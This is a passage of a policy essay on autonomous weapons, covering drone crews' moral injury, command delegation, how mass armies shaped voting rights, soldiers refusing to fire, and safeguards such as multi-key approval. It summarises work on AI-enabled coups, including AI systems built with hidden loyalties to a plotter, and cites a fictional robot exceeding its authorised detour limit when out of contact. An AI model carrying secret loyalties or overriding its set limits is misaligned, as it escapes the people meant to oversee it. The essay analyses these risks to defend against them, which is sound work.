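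Strawser's argument is more convincing than Kahn's. Few people think that a sniper or an artillery crew loses the right to fire once the enemy can no longer hit back. An enemy soldier may also threaten civilians or other troops even if the person attacking him is safe. Kahn's argument is stronger when a powerful country attacks conscripts who threaten nobody it is defending, but then the attack probably lacks a good reason whatever the weapon. Armies may also forget that Strawser's duty applies only if the machine does the job as well as a soldier would, including sparing civilians.

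Supervisors are not always safe. Drone pilots near the front in Ukraine, for example, are prime targets, so they share the danger Kahn has in mind. Weapons that need no radio link would let many of these pilots move further back.

### Stress and moral injury among drone crews

People who kill from a distance can still suffer psychologically. A drone crew may watch a man for days, see him with his children, kill him and then watch relatives collect the body. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for lasting distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) often stems from fear for one's life, but moral injury can occur without that fear.

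Most of the figures on drone pilots' mental health come from the US Air Force. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After they adjusted for age, deployments and earlier mental health problems, the rates of mental health diagnoses and counselling did not differ significantly between the two groups. But many problems may be missing from the records, because a pilot who reports one can lose permission to fly.

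Wayne Chappelle and colleagues used anonymous surveys, which should catch more cases. In one published in 2014, 10.7% of 1,094 crew members reported high distress and 1.6% reported severe symptoms of PTSD. They mostly blamed understaffing, extra duties, shift work and long hours. In another analysis that year, 4.3% of 1,084 drone operators had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. The researchers compared this with 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment. Much of the gap between 1.6% and 4.3% is probably due to how the researchers defined a case.

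These surveys did not measure moral injury directly. In a 2018 New York Times Magazine article, the journalist Eyal Press described a survey that came closer, of 141 intelligence analysts and officers involved in remote combat. About three-quarters reported grief, remorse or sadness after killings, and many felt this way for a month or longer. Grief after killing someone is not an illness, though, and may be a sign that the moral skills Vallor cares about are intact.

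This is hard to apply to people who supervise autonomous attacks, because these crews aimed their own weapons. Supervisors may see less of the people they kill, which could spare them some distress. But they may also feel responsible for a death they could not have prevented, or learn from the news that a weapon they launched hit a bus. An officer who approved that attack in three seconds might be especially vulnerable to moral injury, knowing that a proper look would have taken half a minute. The complaints about shifts and understaffing probably apply most directly, since armies buy autonomous weapons partly to have fewer people do more.

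### Control from headquarters and delegation to machines

Remote weapons let senior officers direct small actions themselves. In his 2009 essay *Tactical Generals*, the political scientist Peter W. Singer described a four-star general who watched live drone video of a compound for two hours. The general decided it was a lawful target, ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. He may well have judged the target more carefully than a tired captain would have. But nobody was doing the general's own job during those two hours, and the captain learned nothing about making such decisions.

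Autonomous weapons can have the opposite effect when they work beyond the reach of headquarters. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to consult him before taking any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and he approves it later.

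Most people would want that from an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon. By the same logic, a drone with a ten-minute search limit might decide, once out of contact, that its mission justified searching for twelve. The December 2025 draft in Geneva would have ruled out significant changes of this kind. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless use the story to upgrade four principles of mission command, including disciplined initiative, from partly applicable to machines to applicable, which the story cannot support because they wrote its ending themselves.

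The version of the control requirement an army follows partly determines how much power moves up or down the chain of command. American policy leaves the choice open because it does not require a human in the loop for each use of force, as War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) stresses.

| Requirement | Who gains influence | Staff it needs | Training it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | Whoever receives the video, often a headquarters | Enough approvers for the busiest hours | Spotting the software's mistakes and refusing under pressure |
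| A commander sets limits before launch | The officer who launches the weapon, and the planners | Intelligence, legal and testing staff beforehand | Judging how the weapon fails and where civilians will be |
| A commander states an aim and the machine chooses how to reach it | Junior leaders and the machine | Few operators, but more engineers and technicians | Long exercises with the same machines |

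Approving each strike takes the most people. In the earlier example, one operator could properly check the proposals of 20 drones, so 200 drones would need ten operators at a time, or 30 a day in eight-hour shifts. An army short of good approvers will tend to gather them in one building, which makes it easier for generals to interfere. Requiring approvers to know the area or be in touch with troops there could counteract this.

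Setting limits before launch moves much of the work earlier. A junior officer can then launch a weapon without asking headquarters, provided the officer knows who lives in the search area and how often the software makes mistakes. Specialists have to supply that information. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops such weapons for the Pentagon, had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm (Gallego (2026)). Without such staff, a commander can fill in the time and area limits on a form but has little basis for choosing them.

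Delegating by intent needs fewer operators but requires the most familiarity with the machines. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to train realistically with the machines and designers to work closely with the units that use them. In their example, a supply robot keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a software quirk. Soldiers might think it had grown fond of him and trust it as they would a dog.

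If a battalion at half strength assigns 30 trained people to approve attacks, they cannot hold the line or relieve those who do. Such a unit will prefer limits set before launch, or no limits at all, and it is most likely to break a rule that ignores its shortage of people.

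## How many people it takes to wield armed force

The fewer soldiers an army needs, the fewer people have to agree to fight. Until now, anyone who wanted to use force on a large scale has had to persuade, pay or frighten many others into taking part, and they could refuse, desert or ask for something in return. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and that he would fall if they stopped serving him.

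Soldiers can limit a ruler's power within hours by refusing to shoot. They can also limit it over decades, if a government that needs millions of soldiers has to offer votes or pensions to get them. Autonomous weapons could weaken both limits.

### Mass armies and what their soldiers received

Armies of millions are fairly recent. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, including 443 cases of a country at war in a given year. The average wartime army grew from about 95,000 soldiers in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth. The average share of the population under arms stayed between 1.6% and 1.8% for three centuries, then rose to 3.4% in the twentieth.

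Onorato and colleagues attribute this growth mainly to the railway. Earlier armies fed themselves largely from the land they crossed, so a force of millions would soon have starved. In 1859 France became the first country to make significant use of railways in war, and afterwards the great powers' wartime armies were about two million larger on average. There was no comparable jump after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the "nation in arms". British figures also support the railway explanation. Between 1813 and 1917 the army grew by 1,231%, while the navy, which gains much less from railways, grew by little more than 150%.

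Onorato and colleagues also argue that precision weapons ended the era of the mass army, but their evidence is weaker. After 1970 the share of the population mobilised in wartime fell by about two percentage points, roughly to its level before the railways. Countries with cruise missiles mobilised a smaller share. But great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link between missiles and lower mobilisation disappears if both world wars are left out. Missiles had no clear effect on whether countries kept conscription. So technology greatly increased the number of soldiers states could use, and may since have reduced the number they want.

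Some conscripts seem to have received the vote in return for their service. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,371 country-years since 1817 in countries where some men still lacked the vote, including 47 extensions of the suffrage. Conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only during wars.

The timing helps to explain why rulers extended the vote. If they mainly feared armed men returning home, the effect should have been greatest just after a war, and conscription should have led to other democratic reforms as well. If they were compensating men for risking their lives, they should have granted the vote during the war to those who were serving. The results fit compensation better, since Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and democratic reforms other than voting rights. In the United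 States in the 1860s, for example, immigrants who declared that they intended to become citizens gained the vote and also became liable to conscription. Still, the evidence covers only 47 extensions of the vote, and it is sometimes hard to say exactly when a country introduced conscription.

Mass armies also affected who paid for the state. Scheve and Stasavage tested whether governments began to tax large inheritances heavily because more people could vote or because they had mobilised the population for war. They found very strong evidence for mobilisation and little for the vote. Veterans also gained directly. The first large public pension system in the United States served Civil War veterans and their families.

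The vote may also have spread for other reasons. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, argue that European elites shared power to avoid revolution. Between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform. Vesperoni, in *Democracy and International Conflict*, suggests that elites shared power to wage war more effectively. Poorer citizens paid less of the tax for weapons, so giving them a say over military spending made a country more willing to arm against its rivals.

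These explanations have different implications for a government that fights with machines. If men earned the vote by serving, the government now has less service to reward. If elites shared power because they feared revolution, machines that make repression cheaper reduce that fear. In Aidt and Jensen's model, a threatened elite compares the cost of repression with everything it would lose in future by sharing power. Suppose it would lose 2 units a year and values each year at 90% of the year before, for a total loss of 20. The elite extends the vote if repression costs 25, but represses if machines cut that cost to 10. In Vesperoni's account, the incentive to share power largely remains, because someone still has to agree to pay for the machines.

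All of this evidence concerns how people gained rights, and keeping them may be easier. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1972, and neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer needed to draft.

### Troops who refused and troops who obeyed

On 26 February 1917, by the old Russian calendar, men of the Volynsky regiment fired into a crowd in Petrograd and killed dozens of people. The next morning they refused to go out again, killed their commander and called on neighbouring regiments to join them. Much of the garrison had joined them by nightfall, and the tsar abdicated within the week.

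In Manila in February 1986, civilians blocked the path of armoured vehicles and offered the marines food and flowers. The marines turned back. Helicopter crews ordered to attack a rebel camp landed there and changed sides, and President Ferdinand Marcos soon fled the country.

Other troops have obeyed orders to fire on civilians. At Amritsar in 1919, fifty riflemen under a British officer fired 1,650 rounds into a crowd in an enclosed space, killing 379 people by the official count and probably many more. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters. His superiors replaced him and he went to prison, but his troops still entered the city, along with units from other regions. The army killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more.

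Individual cases cannot show how often refusal changes the outcome. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The non-violent ones succeeded about twice as often, and campaigns did better when members of the security forces changed sides. But soldiers also abandon rulers they think are about to fall, so some of these defections may have resulted from the campaign's success rather than caused it.

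Amritsar shows that killing a crowd never took many people. Governing India took far more, including soldiers, policemen, clerks and tax collectors, most of them Indian. Many people who don't want to serve a ruler evade service rather than confront him openly. *Drafting the Great Army* (Rouanet and Piano, 2023) calls draft evasion the one major obstacle to Napoleon's conscription system. A ruler who can buy machines instead of drafting men avoids that obstacle, but he still needs people to govern the country.

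### A thousand soldiers or ten operators

Suppose a ruler loses an election, refuses to leave, and orders his forces to shoot the crowd in the square outside his palace. Those forces could be a thousand soldiers with rifles, or a thousand armed robots controlled by ten operators in a bunker.

These robots are not autonomous weapons, because an operator must approve every shot. The operator examines each target on live video, understands how the robot works and can take as long as necessary. This would satisfy most definitions of meaningful human control. If each check takes 30 seconds, the ten operators can still approve 1,200 shots an hour.

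To compare the two versions, assume that each person decides independently and that the attack collapses if at least a fifth of them refuse. The refusal rates are invented.

| Who carries out the order | Chance that each person refuses | Chance that the attack collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 soldiers | 30% | Almost 100% |
| 10 operators picked at random | 30% | 85% |
| 10 operators picked for loyalty | 2% | Less than 2% |

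Needing ten operators instead of a thousand soldiers helps the ruler mainly because he can choose them, and ten fanatics are much easier to find than a thousand. The smaller number alone helps him little. Ten operators picked at random would still probably stop him. If only 5% of people were inclined to refuse, and a fifth of the group had to refuse to stop him, he would even be slightly safer with the soldiers. The chance that at least a fifth would refuse is about 9% with ten operators and almost zero with a thousand soldiers.

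In reality, whether people obey or refuse depends partly on those around them. Refusal spread through Petrograd because soldiers could see and talk to one another, and the crowd in Manila could talk to the marines. A crowd cannot talk to an operator in a bunker or offer him food. If one operator walks out, a colleague can take over his hundred robots, whereas a soldier who leaves usually takes his rifle and may turn it on the ruler.

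Autonomous weapons could further reduce the number of people needed to wield armed force. If the weapons chose their own targets, one person with the right codes, possibly the ruler, might be enough.

### Seizing a state, and no longer needing its citizens

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply similar reasoning to a whole state. They argue that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that sufficiently capable AI could replace both. They describe three dangers. A leader could have the state's AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that appear to obey the law. A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, break into other systems and design new weapons.

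Autonomous weapons used in a coup wouldn't have to defeat the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other troops stayed in their barracks. Software with a secret loyalty to a plotter is a particular worry in weapons because an army may install the same software on thousands of them. A plotter who recruits a thousand soldiers risks that one of them will talk, but with software he needs to corrupt only the people who write it or can change it. However, investigators may need to find only one altered copy to expose the plot.

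Most of this would require much more general AI than today's weapons have. A drone that compares camera images with a target profile could help surround a parliament, but it couldn't run a ministry, negotiate with the provinces or get people to go to work. No coup of this kind has happened. But armies may buy the machines years before anyone thinks of misusing them, and it is easier to check whose orders they will follow before delivery than during a crisis.

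*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower danger that could arise without anyone planning it. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and military service. If AI does more of the work and machines do more of the fighting, governments can neglect citizens with fewer consequences for themselves. Each step may look sensible, such as using machines to fill posts for which the army cannot find recruits, and competition with other states discourages governments from stopping.

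Oil states are a partial comparison. A government that lives on oil needs its citizens' taxes less, and Ingesson and colleagues controlled for oil and mineral revenue because it may free rulers from bargaining with conscripts. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens, though Norway still needed people to staff the state and defend it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that no longer need their citizens for either task.

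### Technicians, human crimes and machines that refuse

Machines also need people to make their chips and explosives, charge their batteries, repair their motors and update their software when an opponent learns to jam it. Ukraine's drone war has required a great many people, and drones have not adequately replaced the country's infantry. Technicians could strike, and foreign suppliers could stop deliveries.

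Technicians could make it hard for a ruler to sustain months of fighting or repression, but they might not be able to stop a massacre that takes one afternoon. If a thousand robots are already in a square with batteries and ammunition, their mechanics may learn about the order to shoot from the news, and the engineer who wrote the guidance software may have left the company years ago. A ruler can also replace suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

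Armies of human soldiers do not reliably protect freedom. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscript armies make coups less likely, although the American general George Marshall believed that citizen-soldiers protect a country from "a group of schemers". The organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda were able to find the very large number of killers they needed.

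This record shows that requiring many people to wield force is an unreliable protection, but requiring few may still be less safe. Ingesson and colleagues compared conscript armies only with other human armies, whose soldiers can also refuse orders. An elected government might even be safer with machines if ambitious colonels could not turn them against it. But a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would then also have less to fear from the colonels.

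Engineers could try to build the refusal into the machines. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. A robot might, for example, refuse to fire on unarmed people inside its own country. Fear of prison might make a soldier obey such an order, but the robot would apply its rule every time. If the safeguard worked, even ten fanatical operators could not make the robot shoot them.

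Whether a rule against shooting unarmed protesters restrains armed robots depends on who writes the rule and who can change it. A defence minister who controls software updates can delete it overnight, or keep it and have the robots classify protesters with umbrellas as armed. Soldiers' reluctance to shoot varies from person to person, and no one can remove it from all of them at once. Companies can also use updates to remove limits they have promoted as safety features. In January 2025 the Chinese manufacturer DJI removed the software barriers that had kept its drones out of restricted areas in the United States, such as those around airports, and replaced them with warnings.

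A refusal rule also complicates the idea of human control, because it makes the robot disobey the operator. The people who wrote the rule control the robot in advance, and later users cannot override them. This is acceptable if the rule comes from a legitimate process and nobody in the chain of command can change it alone. If a contractor wrote it in secret, the contractor has power over the army.

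### Police and borders

Police may use force much less freely than soldiers in combat. An army may attack enemy soldiers because of their status, even while they sleep. The ICRC notes that human rights law allows officials to use force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort, and in proportion to the threat. The UN's 1990 principles on police firearms allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life, and normally require a warning first.

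A machine that fires when a person matches a target profile can hardly meet this standard, because it would have to recognise that the person is about to kill someone and that talking, waiting or a lesser injury would not prevent it. The same standard applies at a border, where a migrant who climbs a fence is not threatening anyone's life, whereas a soldier who crosses a front line with a rifle is usually a lawful target. The ICRC says the use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons in law enforcement would likely be incompatible with human rights law.

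Security forces already use remotely controlled weapons. In 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. San Francisco's city council voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The same year, the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled device above a checkpoint in Hebron that can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. In Haiti, a government task force began attacking gangs with explosive drones in 2025. One attack that September killed at least eight children, according to residents.

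In Dallas a person decided to set off the explosives. The device in Hebron is remote-controlled, and nothing suggests that the drones in Haiti chose their own targets, so these cases are not evidence that police use autonomous weapons. They do show that officials adopt remote weapons for situations they consider exceptional, and that voters can sometimes stop them.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not protect protesters from their own government. Since a 2001 amendment, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has excluded riots and other disturbances that do not amount to armed conflict. Unless a protocol based on the Geneva elements set a wider scope, it would restrict a government's use of autonomous weapons against an enemy army but not against its own protesters.

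### Armed groups and criminals

Cheap weapons can also let more people use armed force. A gang may need fewer members to attack a police station, just as a government may need fewer soldiers to control a city. A person doesn't have to be brave to attack with a drone, and one that can carry a grenade costs a few hundred dollars.

In August 2025 an armed group in Antioquia, Colombia, attacked a police helicopter with a drone, and at least a dozen officers died. Mexican cartels have also dropped explosives from drones. In the publicly known attacks by such groups, a person generally pilots the drone. As of late 2026, there is no well-documented case of an armed group using a drone that chose its own victims.

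That could change quickly, because guidance modules and minicomputers like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones are cheap and easy to buy. An armed group would still need software that recognises targets, but could copy or steal it, and may care less than an army does if the software makes mistakes. A News reported that, before the November 2026 conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons targeting people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibit them.

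A ban on autonomous weapons would mainly reduce supply. If armies did not order millions of these weapons, there would be fewer to steal, fewer trained specialists to hire and less ready-made software to copy. A gang could still write its own software, and a capable programmer might be able to adapt last-mile guidance, which would remain legal.

Protesters with armed drones might make a ruler with armed robots hesitate, so some people might welcome this spread of force. But the drones would also give wavering soldiers a reason to shoot, and the groups best prepared to use them are seldom peaceful protesters. Attacks by gangs may also persuade voters to let the police have more machines, so the spread of weapons to criminals can concentrate more force in the state.

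### Sharing control

The ruler's ten operators show that human control and widely shared control are separate requirements. People control every robot in the square, but they are too few, and one man chose them all. Widely shared control can also amount to very little, as when a legislature, a court and a hundred officers all approve the release of a swarm whose behaviour none of them can predict.

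A strict rule on human control can increase the number of people involved, because one operator can properly supervise only so many machines at once. Limits set before launch don't have this side effect, because one officer can enter the same limits for a thousand drones.

A law could set minimum crew sizes directly. If the thousand robots needed 100 operators instead of ten, and the army picked them at random, the chance that at least a fifth of them would refuse to shoot would rise from 85% to about 99%. But if the ruler could pick 100 operators as loyal as his original ten, that chance would fall to almost zero. To prevent this, the army would have to rotate operators and draw them from many units, and someone other than the ruler would have to control appointments. Minimum crews are also expensive, and an army that is short of infantry would resent them.

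Requiring several people to authorise an attack takes fewer staff, but they have to be independent of one another. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, which protects against a rogue officer but not against the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. For armed machines used inside a country, the law could require approval from both the government and a judge. Using cryptography, the machines could check for approval themselves and stay locked unless, say, three of five key holders had agreed. The army, the government, the legislature, a court and an independent inspector might each hold a key. The same keys could protect the refusal rule against secret changes. The lock would be only as reliable as the engineers who built it. The ruler might also threaten the key holders, although he would have to threaten three of them in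 different institutions.

A law can require the legislature's permission before force is used, or let the legislature veto it afterwards. Germany's constitution allows the government to use soldiers against organised armed insurgents under strict conditions, but the government must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, demands it. A veto lets the government act quickly in a real emergency, but a massacre can be over before a parliament meets, so requiring permission is safer for machines that can kill within minutes. A parliament controlled by the ruler's party may give permission anyway.

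The most direct protection is to keep autonomous weapons out of domestic politics. American law has restricted the army's role in policing since 1878, though the Insurrection Act gives presidents a broad exception. A stricter law could forbid police to own armed robots, bar the army from using its own against civilians, and require the army to store most of them far from the capital. Countries with no enemy on their territory would lose little by adopting such a law.

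A ban on using autonomous weapons at home would be harder to write for a country under invasion. Ukraine's army, for example, uses drones inside its own borders every day, and a complete ban on domestic use would deprive it of them. The law would have to allow the weapons in a defined combat zone and keep them locked everywhere else. It would then matter a great deal who could draw that zone, because a ruler who could draw it alone could include places where people were protesting against him.
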